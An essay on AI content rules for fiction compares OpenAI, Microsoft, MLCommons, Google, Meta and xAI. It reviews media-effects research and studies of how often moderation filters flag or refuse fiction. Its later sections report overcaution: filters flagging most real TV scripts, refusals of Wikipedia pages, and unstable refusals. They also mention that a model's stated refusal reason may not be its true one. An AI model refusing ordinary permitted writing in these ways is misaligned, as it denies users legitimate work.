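OpenAI has considered allowing more explicit material for adults since at least 2024. After it released the first Model Spec in May of that year, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to permit erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

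The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and users expected the change in December. One user asked ChatGPT about the plan, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. The user described the exchange on the company's forum in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. A model's answer is poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the user also reasonably asked what OpenAI would count as erotica.

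OpenAI had still not released ChatGPT's adult-content mode by September 2026. According to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, OpenAI had postponed the mode repeatedly and no longer had a launch date, and the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotic content.

OpenAI has introduced stricter rules for teenagers, but not yet the more permissive rules for adults that it discussed. In December 2025, it told its models to take extra care with graphic content and romantic or sexualized roleplay when the user is under 18 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). It also began using software to estimate users' ages. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats users as teenagers until they prove they are adults. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes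 the teen version that followed on 18 August 2026, which has tighter limits on violence and on explicit or graphic material. An adult horror writer whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets those limits too, and if she proves her age, she gets only the ordinary rules.

Erotica and gore fall under a system-level rule, which OpenAI can vary by age without changing any of its root rules, so the structure of the Spec did not cause the delay. OpenAI would still have to decide what adults may read and be reasonably sure who is an adult.

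### Microsoft's single scale

Companies that build products on AI models often add a separate moderation classifier. Microsoft sells one called Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter on the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts blocks anything rated medium or high, and customers can adjust the threshold for each category.

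Microsoft's general definitions of these levels, published in 2024 and 2025, combine several criteria. Journalistic, scientific and medical uses of violent or sexual terms count as safe. Low severity includes stories set in fictional worlds and other low-intensity depictions. Medium severity includes fantasies, glorification and promotion of harm at medium intensity. High severity includes explicit depictions of severe injury or abuse, and endorsement or glorification of severe harm.

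A realistic novel about a massacre might have a narrator who survives by hiding under her brother's body. The author describes the wounds for several pages because she wants readers to understand what the soldiers did, and the chapter clearly condemns them. Under Microsoft's definitions, the chapter still belongs at the high severity level because it depicts severe injury explicitly. The definitions mention fictional settings only at the low level, and condemning the violence doesn't lower the score.

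Suppose a gang in a cheerful short story beats up a shopkeeper, mostly off the page, and the narrator admires the gang for it. The story glorifies violence, but at moderate intensity, so it belongs at medium severity. The standard filter should block both this story and the novel that condemns violence. If a fiction app raises its threshold so that the filter blocks only high-severity text, the filter will allow the story but still block the novel.

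Because one score has to represent both how graphic a text is and what attitude it takes, a customer can't allow graphic scenes while blocking glorification. Any threshold high enough to allow a massacre scene also allows a text that celebrates a massacre. Separate scores would solve this problem if a classifier could measure attitude accurately.

Microsoft's scale is easier to defend for the customers who probably use it most. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to describe wounds for several pages, however humane the purpose. A school might reasonably take the same view. Like parents who use ESRB's game ratings, these customers care more about a passage's intensity than its moral. The scale fits poorly when a company that sells writing software adopts it with the standard settings.

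### Enable, encourage or endorse

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems, makes a clearer distinction. Its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, sorts dangerous replies into hazard categories. For violent crime, a reply counts as hazardous if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, and the list doesn't include describing it. The massacre chapter would pass this test, however detailed it was, but a pamphlet calling for another massacre would fail.

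MLCommons extends its test to replies that contain or describe the sexual exploitation of children, which makes that rule subject-based. It also handles adult sexual content by subject, but treats it as a hazard only in some settings, because a system built for erotic fiction has a different purpose from one built for customer service. Much like OpenAI, MLCommons changes its test with the subject, but it uses plainer verbs.

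The definitions classify a *reply* by whether it endorses violence. This leaves a gap, because a reply that consists entirely of a murderer's boast contains only endorsement. The gap matters in practice because Meta based the hazard categories of its Llama Guard classifiers on this list. Developers can put such a classifier between a model and its users, where it will evaluate the boast in isolation.

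### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's written rules give art more room than OpenAI's. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars people from using its models to produce hate speech, incitement to violence or pornography, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. The exceptions apply to hatred as well as to sex and violence, so they could cover the novel with the bigoted narrator, which OpenAI's clause leaves in doubt.

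The guidelines for Gemini, Google's chatbot, are stricter. Google doesn't want Gemini to produce shocking or gratuitous violence, explicitly including fictional violence. It also rules out erotica and depictions of sexual assault, though it considers artistic purposes when it evaluates what Gemini writes. Whether violence is gratuitous depends on its purpose, so the wounds in the massacre chapter are gratuitous only if the book doesn't need them. Wattpad's reviewers face the same question about sex scenes, but they can read the rest of the story, which Gemini may not have.

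Meta's public rules hardly address fiction. The use policy for its Llama models prohibits promoting or encouraging violence and terrorism, but leaves developers to decide whether a villain's speech counts. Its internal standards were more specific. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document for staff about what its chatbots could produce. The document limited violent images by level of detail, allowing a fight between adults but no gore or death. It also permitted chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. This is a good argument for publishing such rules, since objections from parents would probably have forced Meta to remove the passage sooner.

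Elon Musk's company xAI has the most permissive rules of the large American developers. In late 2025, it published instructions for its chatbot Grok that placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes. xAI still barred sexual material about children, but it also told Grok not to assume that a word such as "girl" meant a minor. AO3's volunteers likewise don't assume that a character is a minor when the character's age is unclear.

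Weeks later, Grok caused an international scandal when users had it produce sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, of children. Governments opened investigations, and xAI restricted the editing of photographs of real people. A rule against sexual images of real people would have protected the victims without restricting fiction, so the scandal suggests that a company that dislikes restrictions in general may neglect the ones it needs. It is weaker evidence that permissive rules for fiction are dangerous, though some cite it as proof of that.

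### Should a model be stricter than a library?

Most AI companies would not let their models write *Lolita* or *American Psycho* in full, though a good public library will lend either book to an adult without asking why. The companies have some good reasons for being stricter, but these reasons support some of their rules better than others.

Unlike a library, which lends what other people wrote, a model composes the text itself. If the result is vile, a journalist can accurately report that the company's product wrote it, and OpenAI's stated goals include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. A model also writes on request, so it could produce a new extremist tract for each of a thousand readers, adapted to their ages and grievances, while a library with one copy can only lend that copy.

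The natural reply is that writing a character's words for someone else doesn't mean agreeing with them. A ghostwriter who drafts a murderer's boast for a novelist hasn't defended murder, and the novelist decides whether to keep it. OpenAI allows a model to edit a gory chapter because the user already has the chapter. Similar reasoning applies to writing a new one, since readers can already find thousands and one more adds almost nothing to the risk. The thousand customised tracts would add more risk, so the concern about authorship supports OpenAI's rule against propaganda much better than its rule against gore.

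Children are the second reason. Unlike a librarian, a chatbot can't see who is asking, and a warning on the cover won't help if the model is writing the book as the child reads it. Elgan argued that by launching a safer version for teenagers, OpenAI had admitted that it could make ChatGPT less harmful for everyone and had chosen not to. That may be true of features designed to keep people talking, but it is much less convincing about fiction, since a scene can be wrong for a thirteen-year-old and suitable for a forty-year-old writing a war novel. Cinemas and game shops have worked on that assumption for decades.

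Separate rules for adults protect children only if the company can tell which users are children and the children's version works. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for parents, found that the promised safeguards were not working as OpenAI had said. This is a fair argument for postponing the adult mode, but a weaker one for permanently giving adults the teenagers' rules, since those rules failed the test.

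The third reason is that someone who wants real instructions can use a story as a pretext to ask for them. OpenAI notes that the model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about what a user intends or will do with the text. This is less of a concern for libraries, because novelists don't write their books in response to borrowers' questions.

A company can judge the text a model writes instead of the person asking for it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, describes a training method that does this, introduced with GPT-5. The company's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone planning a holiday display, a pupil with a school project or a person building explosives. A model trained mainly to refuse answers or declines based on the user's apparent intent. The newer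 method trains the model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits.

Applied to fiction, the method gives everyone the same scene without the details someone could use to do harm. An honest novelist hardly needs those details, and a dishonest user gets only a story. The risk that people will use fiction as a pretext is therefore a strong argument for limiting instructions in any context, as OpenAI does. It doesn't justify refusing scenes that contain no usable details, which include most murders in fiction.

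A library's books are finished, but a model asked to write a novel's second chapter can't draw on later chapters that may show whether the book endorses the harm it depicts. The writer can provide context by pasting in an outline or the chapters so far. OpenAI's 2026 revision of its rules may make this easier, since Newsroom America reports that the revision added a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

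A user can easily invent an outline, however. A promise that the recruiter will be disgraced in the last chapter is much like the quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf, added to excuse the rest of the book. It doesn't justify writing a complete recruitment leaflet, because the user can take the leaflet and never write the novel. The model doesn't need such a promise to write the murderer's boast, because the boast contains nothing the user could apply outside the story.

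## Does a story's attitude to harm change its effect on people?

A rule against glorifying violence makes most sense if stories that approve of violence do more harm than stories that criticize it. If both kinds affect readers in much the same way, a company does little to protect readers by distinguishing between them. Psychologists have tested parts of this premise since the 1960s, though mostly with films and games.

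### Bandura's experiment

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the best-known test in 1965. He showed 66 nursery-school children a short film in which an adult attacked an inflatable Bobo doll in ways that children were unlikely to invent, such as hitting it with a mallet while shouting odd phrases. The film had three endings, and 22 children saw each one. In one, a second adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and handed out sweets. In another, the second adult scolded and spanked the attacker. In the third, the film stopped after the attack.

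Each child then played in a room with a similar doll while observers recorded which acts the child copied. The children who had seen the punishment copied the fewest. Those who had seen the praise did not copy significantly more than those who had seen no consequences. Condemning the aggression apparently discouraged imitation, but approving of it added little to the effect of just showing it. A rule against glorification doesn't fit this result well, because it treats neutral depiction like condemnation and allows both.

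Bandura then offered the children juice and stickers for every act they could reproduce. According to UTEP's teaching page *Albert Bandura*, the group that had seen the punishment now showed it had learned as many aggressive acts as the other two. The ending had changed how the children chose to behave without changing what they had learned to do. Macmillan, which adapted Bandura's chart for a textbook, also notes that the children had learned more than they first showed.

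Hitting a toy made to be hit is a poor measure of violence, and some children may have guessed what the adults wanted. But an earlier experiment by Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross, with 80 children, raises a further difficulty for stance-based rules. In its film, a boy-like character called Rocky takes another character's toys by force. Children who saw Rocky get away with it imitated him more than those who saw him beaten. Some called him mean but still copied him and wanted to be like him, because he ended up with the toys.

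### How much stories persuade

Most later research has dealt with adults and opinions. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 people. In the main analysis, 63 of these compared people who received a film, television or radio story with people who received no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the average shift toward the story's message in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the comparison group differ from one another.

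| Outcome | Average shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

A shift of 0.28 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile, which is a substantial change for one story. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.11 in field experiments and 0.32 in laboratories, and the field estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Effects were still detectable in studies that waited at least a day to measure them, but nearly all studies that measured people more than once found that they faded.

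Stories meant mainly to entertain influenced people about as much as stories designed to persuade. This supports the case for strict rules, because it suggests that novelists can influence readers without trying to.

However, the analysis can't show whether a story that favours a harmful act does more damage than one that only depicts it, because it compares people who received a story with people who didn't. Rahmani and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the original researchers expected. Where the researchers expected no particular direction, they recorded the size of the change and ignored its sign, which can only raise the average.

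Many of the stories also encouraged things that few viewers would strongly oppose, such as vaccination, cancer screening or less prejudice toward people with HIV. Rahmani and colleagues note that few of the experiments show stories changing people's broad values, and that attitudes usually shift only on the issue the story deals with. Persuading someone to get a vaccine is presumably much easier than persuading them that murder is admirable.

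The evidence about print is weaker. Rahmani and colleagues left out written stories. An earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found a correlation of 0.19 between receiving a story and holding attitudes that matched it, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The medium made no difference, and results were mixed on whether it mattered if the story was fictional. But *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, found an overall correlation of only 0.063 and no significant effect for printed stories. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), a review of 30 systematic reviews, found that stories had a persuasive advantage overall, but that the evidence comparing them with statistics was mixed.

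Stories written by AI have been studied less. In 2024 Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu took stories from earlier persuasion experiments, had ChatGPT write its own versions, and varied whether readers thought the author was a person or an AI. Readers who thought it was an AI became less absorbed in the story and agreed with it less. The experiments measured beliefs but didn't compare stories that approved of harm with stories that condemned it, so they don't show whether an AI company's rule against endorsement protects anyone.

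### The dispute over violent games

Researchers have followed young people for much longer to see whether those who play violent games become more aggressive. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies, lasting from three months to four years, with more than 17,000 participants in total. After allowing for how aggressive the players were at the start, they found that violent game play had a standardised effect of about 0.11 on physical aggression. The effect fell to about 0.08 when they also allowed for every other factor the studies had measured.

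*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) analysed 28 samples with about 21,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.059 between violent game play and aggression. If both followed a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 young people who played violent games more than average would also be more aggressive than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

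Neither group found signs that journals had published only the positive studies, and their estimates aren't far apart. The groups disagree about what such a small effect means. Prescott and colleagues took theirs as evidence of a real influence. Drummond and colleagues had said in advance that they would treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support one. They admit that the threshold is debatable, since one reviewer of their paper wanted 0.04 and another wanted 0.2. Christopher Ferguson, Drummond's co-author, also objected to Prescott's conclusion, arguing in Scientific American's report that the effect was close to meaningless and might come from flaws in the studies.

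Someone who favours stricter rules can reply that a tiny effect matters if it applies to millions of players, because a slight increase in average aggression could mean many more fights. This is a good argument if the effect is real, but Drummond and colleagues found that it was smaller in studies with better measurements. The correlation was 0.026 in studies with a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in the others. In the ten studies that followed the most good practices, it was 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also slightly smaller in longer studies, although it should be larger there if the harm from playing builds up over time.

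The figure for the ten best studies came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves some caution, and Ferguson has long been a prominent critic of this research. Even so, a real effect should not normally shrink when researchers measure it better. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele reviewed the conflicting meta-analyses in 2019 and thought that they disagreed less than they appeared to, and that the evidence mostly pointed to a small increase in aggression. *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* challenges that conclusion, partly because the meta-analyses differ in quality.

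The argument has continued in 2026 over one set of Czech data. *Study finds little evidence linking violent video games to increased aggression* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that the original researchers found that more aggressive teenagers chose slightly more violent games, but did not find that a change in someone's play affected their later aggression. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and found that teenagers who played more violent games than their peers were more aggressive, but that when a teenager's own play increased, their aggression tended to be lower. The first result could mean that aggressive teenagers like violent games, and the second is the opposite of what a harmful effect would produce. In *Analytical Robustness or Theoretical Preservation*, the original team replied that no reasonable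 way of analysing the data consistently supported the theory that violent games train players to be aggressive.

An experiment can assign games to people, which avoids the problem that players usually choose their own. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) had adults play either *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which the player is a criminal, or *The Sims 3*, a peaceful game about household life, every day for two months. A third group played nothing. The researchers found no significant differences in aggression, empathy or sexist attitudes. Children might react differently. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* linked violent television before school age to aggression that boys reported 11 years later, although their families may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.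 According to the same article, a task force of the American Psychological Association connected violent games with aggression but found too little evidence to connect them with crime.

Almost none of this research accounts for stance. The studies measure how violent a game is. Drummond and colleagues gave credit to those that used independent ratings, including the ESRB's, which don't indicate whether a game presents its violence approvingly. Such ratings would class *Spec Ops: The Line*, which makes players ashamed of an atrocity, as very violent, along with games that make killing look glorious. The research therefore tests subject-based rules, and it gives them little support as a way of preventing aggression in players.

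### Changing the attitude while keeping the harm

A few experiments come closer to testing stance. In 1963 Leonard Berkowitz and Edna Rawlings had an experimenter insult some of a group of students, then showed all of them a boxing scene from the film *Champion*. Some students first heard that the boxer who takes the beating was a scoundrel who deserved it, and others heard a more sympathetic account of him. Among the insulted students, those who thought he deserved the beating were more hostile afterwards toward the experimenter. All the students watched the same scene, so the difference came from the introduction.

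In 2005 Nicholas Carnagey and Craig Anderson ran a similar experiment with a racing game. In one version players gained points for running over pedestrians, in another they lost points for it, and a third had no violence. Both violent versions made players feel more hostile, but only the version that rewarded killing increased aggressive thoughts and behaviour. This is probably the best evidence in favour of asking whether a game rewards harm, as regulators such as Australia's do.

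Neither result is strong enough to base a policy on. Carnagey and Anderson measured aggression by the noise players chose to inflict on an opponent in a contest, and researchers have scored such contests in so many ways that they can easily choose one that gives the result they want. Drummond and colleagues also point out that publication bias exaggerated the short-term effects in experiments on games. They counted roughly 10 to 12 studies of violent games with plans registered in advance, and most found no effect.

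Research on sexual violence is more specific. In 1985 Neil Malamuth and James Check had male students listen to recorded stories of sexual encounters, which varied in whether the woman consented and whether she finally responded with arousal or disgust. Men who heard a rape story in which the victim became aroused were afterwards more likely to believe that women enjoy being forced. Such a story gives its audience a false belief about real women, which is a more definite harm than conveying vague approval. This finding gives some support to rules like Draft2Digital's, which bars rape "framed for titillation", and to Amazon's ban on glorifying rape. It gives much less support to a rule against admiring an invented murderer, because few readers hold a comparable false belief about murder victims.

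Dystopian stories seem to make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports this effect in three experiments. Jones and Paris's own account of the research, reprinted by Brewminate as *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real World Radicalism*, says that violent imagery alone did not have the same effect. *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage heroine fights a cruel government, did have it, but news footage of police using tear gas and water cannons against protesters in Thailand did not.

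The treatment of the violence therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount. But *The Hunger Games* differs from news from Thailand in many other ways, such as its heroine, so Jones and Paris did not isolate the effect of stance. Their result is also awkward for anybody who wants to ban harmful endorsement, because many people think violence against a murderous dictatorship is justified. A rule that removed every story endorsing such violence would remove much respectable fiction about the resistance to the Nazis.

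Fiction doesn't always persuade, either. Kenzo Nera and colleagues found that watching an episode of *The X-Files*, in which government conspiracies are real, didn't make viewers believe in conspiracy theories.

Experiments comparing a likeable wrongdoer with a repellent one are harder to find. An ideal experiment would show readers the same killing committed by a charming man and by a repulsive one, then ask what they thought of killing. In 2012, Anneke de Graaf and colleagues tested something fairly close to part of this, using a written story about two characters with opposing goals. Half of their 120 readers read the story from one character's point of view and half from the other's. Readers identified more with the character whose point of view they read, and their attitudes shifted toward that character's side. A second experiment, with a different story, only partly replicated the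 result.

This is consistent with Booth's worry about *Lolita*, where Humbert controls the whole account. However, de Graaf's characters had an ordinary disagreement, in which a reader can side with either party without moral effort, whereas a reader who starts to like Humbert has to overlook child abuse. Researchers also rarely define "prosocial" and "antisocial" content clearly, according to *A Scoping Review of Prosocial and Antisocial Media Content and Effects* (2025), which covers five decades of work on entertainment.

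### A whole novel

None of these experiments resembles reading a novel over two weeks. Most participants received a short story, a film or an extract that the researchers had chosen, and many answered questions about it immediately. Someone who tested the novel with the boastful murderer in this way would probably use the second chapter, because it is short and vivid. The results would not show how the novel affects readers who finish it.

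In an earlier study, published in 1981, Malamuth and Check used conditions closer to ordinary life. They sent students to full-length films at campus cinemas and surveyed them in class some days later, without telling them the survey was connected to the films. Men who had seen two films that presented sexual violence as having good consequences were more accepting of violence against women than men who had seen other films. The comparison films contained no such violence, so we can't tell from the study whether a film that condemned it would have had the same effect. The study could be repeated with novels, but that would be slow and expensive, and many participants wouldn't finish the book.

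People also choose their own novels. Rahmani and colleagues found no study that both compared stories with other kinds of message and let people choose whether to receive them. A reader who seeks out a book praising murder may already admire murderers. The book may then change little, or it may encourage the person most likely to act on it.

Averages can't settle that last possibility. Suppose a novel pushed one reader in 100,000 toward violence. If all 24,380 people in the persuasion experiments had read it, there would still be a 78% chance that none of them was that reader. Two million copies would be expected to reach about 20 such readers. No experiment rules this out or gives any reason to believe it. Even if it were true, it wouldn't favour stance-based rules in particular, since a disturbed reader can take inspiration from a book that condemns the murderer, just as Booth's friend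 used Huxley's satires as pornography.

### Rules that don't depend on persuading readers

Some rules survive however these disputes turn out, because the harm they address doesn't depend on a reader coming to approve of anything.

A threat harms its target. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that a state may ban threats to protect people from fear and the disruption it causes, as well as from violence. A story about killing a named neighbour, posted through that neighbour's door, does this harm even if it disgusts everyone who reads it and the police catch the killer on the last page. The same reasoning applies to harassment.

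People who have already decided to do harm need a method, and usable instructions give them one whether or not the text approves of the harm. Bandura's second result applies here too, because the children who saw the attacker punished still learned the attack. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after using *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that reportedly began as a crime novel. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a lawsuit by the victims' families, and the publisher later settled. If the author had kept both the plot and the working details, the novel would have been about as useful to the killer as the manual was.

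The argument applies only where the details are accurate, dangerous and hard to find. In those cases a company doesn't need evidence about the average reader, because a single reader can use the details to cause harm.

Bans on sexual photographs and videos of children have the clearest justification. Making them involves abusing a child, and each further copy harms that child again. The US Supreme Court relied on this in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) when it allowed states to ban such material without proving it obscene. The justification also covers realistic fakes of an actual child, because their circulation harms the child even though nobody photographed the scene.

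Written fiction about an invented child has no such victim, so a ban on it needs other reasons. One is that an abuser might show a story to a child to make abuse seem normal, and another is that the material might encourage adults who are already attracted to children, as the prosecutor argued in Lauren Mastrosa's case. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court found the link between the material and its effect on an audience too indirect to justify banning computer-made images that involved no real child. Researchers can hardly test that effect directly, since no ethics committee would let them give people the material to see whether it encourages them.

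An AI company can still defend a complete ban on sexual material about children without that evidence. Its model would be writing the material on request, and the company can refuse to take part in that whatever the reader does next. The ban also restricts literature fairly little, provided novelists can still write about abuse without sexual detail. It becomes harder to defend when it stops a survivor from describing plainly what happened to her.

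A company could defend a rule against endorsing hatred on similar grounds. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that public hatred harms its targets, even if it wins no converts, by undermining their assurance that others accept them as equal members of society. On this view a story's attitude matters, because a novel that exposes a bigot doesn't present his targets as unwelcome. But Waldron was writing about lasting, public material such as posters and leaflets, and his argument applies much less easily to a chapter that a novelist has drafted with a chatbot and shown to nobody.

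## How often do AI filters flag ordinary fiction?

Published rates range from 0.07% to 69%, partly because researchers tested different material: whole television scripts, encyclopedia articles, questions about novels and requests for game puzzles. The rates also differ because some studies counted how often a moderation classifier flagged a text, while others counted how often a model refused a request. None measured how often a current model's filters stop an ordinary chapter of a novel, but the results do show which kinds of fiction tend to be flagged or refused.

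### Eighty-one television scripts

During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, a group of American researchers wondered whether ChatGPT could write a good television script. According to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), they often couldn't get a script at all, so they decided to study the content filter instead. A summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode, for example, triggered a red warning that the content might break OpenAI's policies.

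For *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues collected up to three synopses of each episode in the first seasons of 100 popular shows, which gave them 3,309 synopses of 1,392 episodes. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, write scripts from every synopsis. For comparison, they found real scripts from 81 of the shows.

They then sent all the scripts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use directly. For each text, it returned a score from 0 to 1 in 11 categories, including violence, harassment and sexual content involving minors. A score above a category's threshold counted as a violation, and one violation flagged the whole text. The researchers couldn't see the thresholds, so they estimated them by comparing the highest unflagged score with the lowest flagged one. The thresholds were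 about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content and 0.01 for instructions on self-harm. Because the same text could receive slightly different scores on different runs, they checked each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

The endpoint flagged 56 of the 81 real scripts, or 69%. That included half of the scripts rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may not suit younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13, so many of the flagged shows were rated suitable for viewers not much older than ChatGPT's youngest users. The endpoint flagged only 18.6% of the scripts generated by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those generated by GPT-4.

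Length probably explains part of this gap. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in a trial of the prompt. A script 20 times as long has many more places where a fight could occur. If every stretch of 576 words had an independent 6% chance of triggering a flag, a full-length script would have a 72% chance. The endpoint may not have treated long texts that way, but the calculation shows that a 69% flag rate for full scripts could reflect a much lower rate for individual scenes.

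The models may also have toned down the stories. The longest synopses, which describe an episode scene by scene, set off the filter more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. A writer who asked for the episode might therefore have received an acceptable script with some of the story missing.

### Why violence set off most of the flags

Both real and generated scripts scored far higher for violence than for any other category. The five shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, each with more than 45% flagged. *Game of Thrones* is a famously violent fantasy, and the other four are superhero shows with frequent fights.

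Mahomed and colleagues also found that animation, crime, drama, fantasy, horror, science fiction and thrillers each made a flag more likely, after controlling for age rating and a show's other genres. The animated shows scored high for harassment, which is unsurprising since they included *South Park* and *The Simpsons*. Mysteries were slightly less likely to be flagged, perhaps because so much of a mystery is people talking about a death that has already happened. Romance made no difference, possibly because the models avoided writing sexual scenes.

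Television contains a lot of violence, so a filter for violence will flag a lot of television. But OpenAI's filter and others also seem to have been stricter than broadcasters are. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation services, including ones from Google and Anthropic, and found that they were likely to flag screen violence even when it was mild enough for a PG-13 film.

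Individual words cause some of these flags. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, reports that its genuine false positives came mainly from alarming words in harmless contexts. Some developers remove such words in advance. *Trailer Reimagined* (2026) describes a system for making film trailers that replaces words such as "killed" and "corpse" in a plot synopsis with "REDACTED" before a language model reads it, so that the model's filters don't interrupt the work. This system would leave the murderer's boast about the mayor's table and the wreath unchanged, but it would redact the word "corpse" in a detective's sober report. The precaution shows that the developers expected the filters to interrupt them, but not how often that would have happened.

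### A flag is not a refusal

A flag from the endpoint did not necessarily stop anyone from getting a script, although Penn Engineering's headline finding was that ChatGPT "routinely censors" famous shows. In late 2023, ChatGPT wrote its whole reply even when the filter had flagged the request. The website then showed the text unchanged, added an orange warning or hid the text behind a red notice. Developers who used the models directly always received the text and could decide how to handle the flag.

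Some of the GPT-4 "scripts" in the audit were refusals in which the model apologised that the material might be explicit. This complicates the comparison between the two models, because an apology contains no violence and would normally pass the filter. A model that refused every request could therefore have a flag rate near zero without writing any scripts.

The audit is now mainly of historical interest. Within weeks, OpenAI replaced the endpoint version that Mahomed and colleagues had tested. Their first checks of the new version showed major differences, but they could no longer run the old one to compare the two properly.

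### Stories that people actually asked for

The fiction people request from chatbots may differ from television scripts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from a free website where people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish the results. It found 195,271 in which someone asked for fiction, including roleplay and fan fiction. OpenAI's moderation system or the program Detoxify had flagged 35% of these as toxic.

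Subtracting the fiction from the totals leaves 378,182 other conversations. The programs flagged about 7% of these, so fiction was almost five times as likely to be flagged.

Many of those flags were probably correct under OpenAI's rules, since 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit. The website required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted material they couldn't get elsewhere. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of these conversations. A single flagged message also labelled the whole conversation toxic, so a long collaboration on a novel had more chances to be labelled than one question about grammar. The 35% is a good estimate of how often fiction triggers a filter, but it doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong.

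### Fewer refusals, more warnings

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's newer models and newer endpoint repeatedly between July and September of that year for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They used 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as policing, religion and abortion, asking each model to repeat a page and sending the same page to the endpoint.

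The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. An encyclopedia article is much milder than a script, so the fall from 69% to 2.4% doesn't show that the endpoint had become more tolerant of drama. Violence still accounted for 81.5% of the flagged pages. The flagged pages included many articles describing police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

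Most of the gap between GPT-4.1's refusal rate and GPT-5's much lower one comes from refusals that cited the length of the page. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of the pages. Some of GPT-4.1's length refusals may have had another cause, because a model's stated reason isn't always its real one and GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer articles. Dai and colleagues also left out replies that neither repeated the page nor openly refused, which they found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. A count like this would miss a reply that gave a novelist a mild summary of a stabbing instead of the scene requested.

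Refusals also changed from week to week. In early September 2025, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them, though OpenAI announced no change of policy. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the same page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. A single test of a borderline story may therefore not predict the result of the next attempt, and it is even less reliable a month later.

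In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) chose 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to restrict, including *Lolita*, and 200 with no record of such a request. In February 2026 they asked six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and two Chinese companies, 17 questions about each book. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals.

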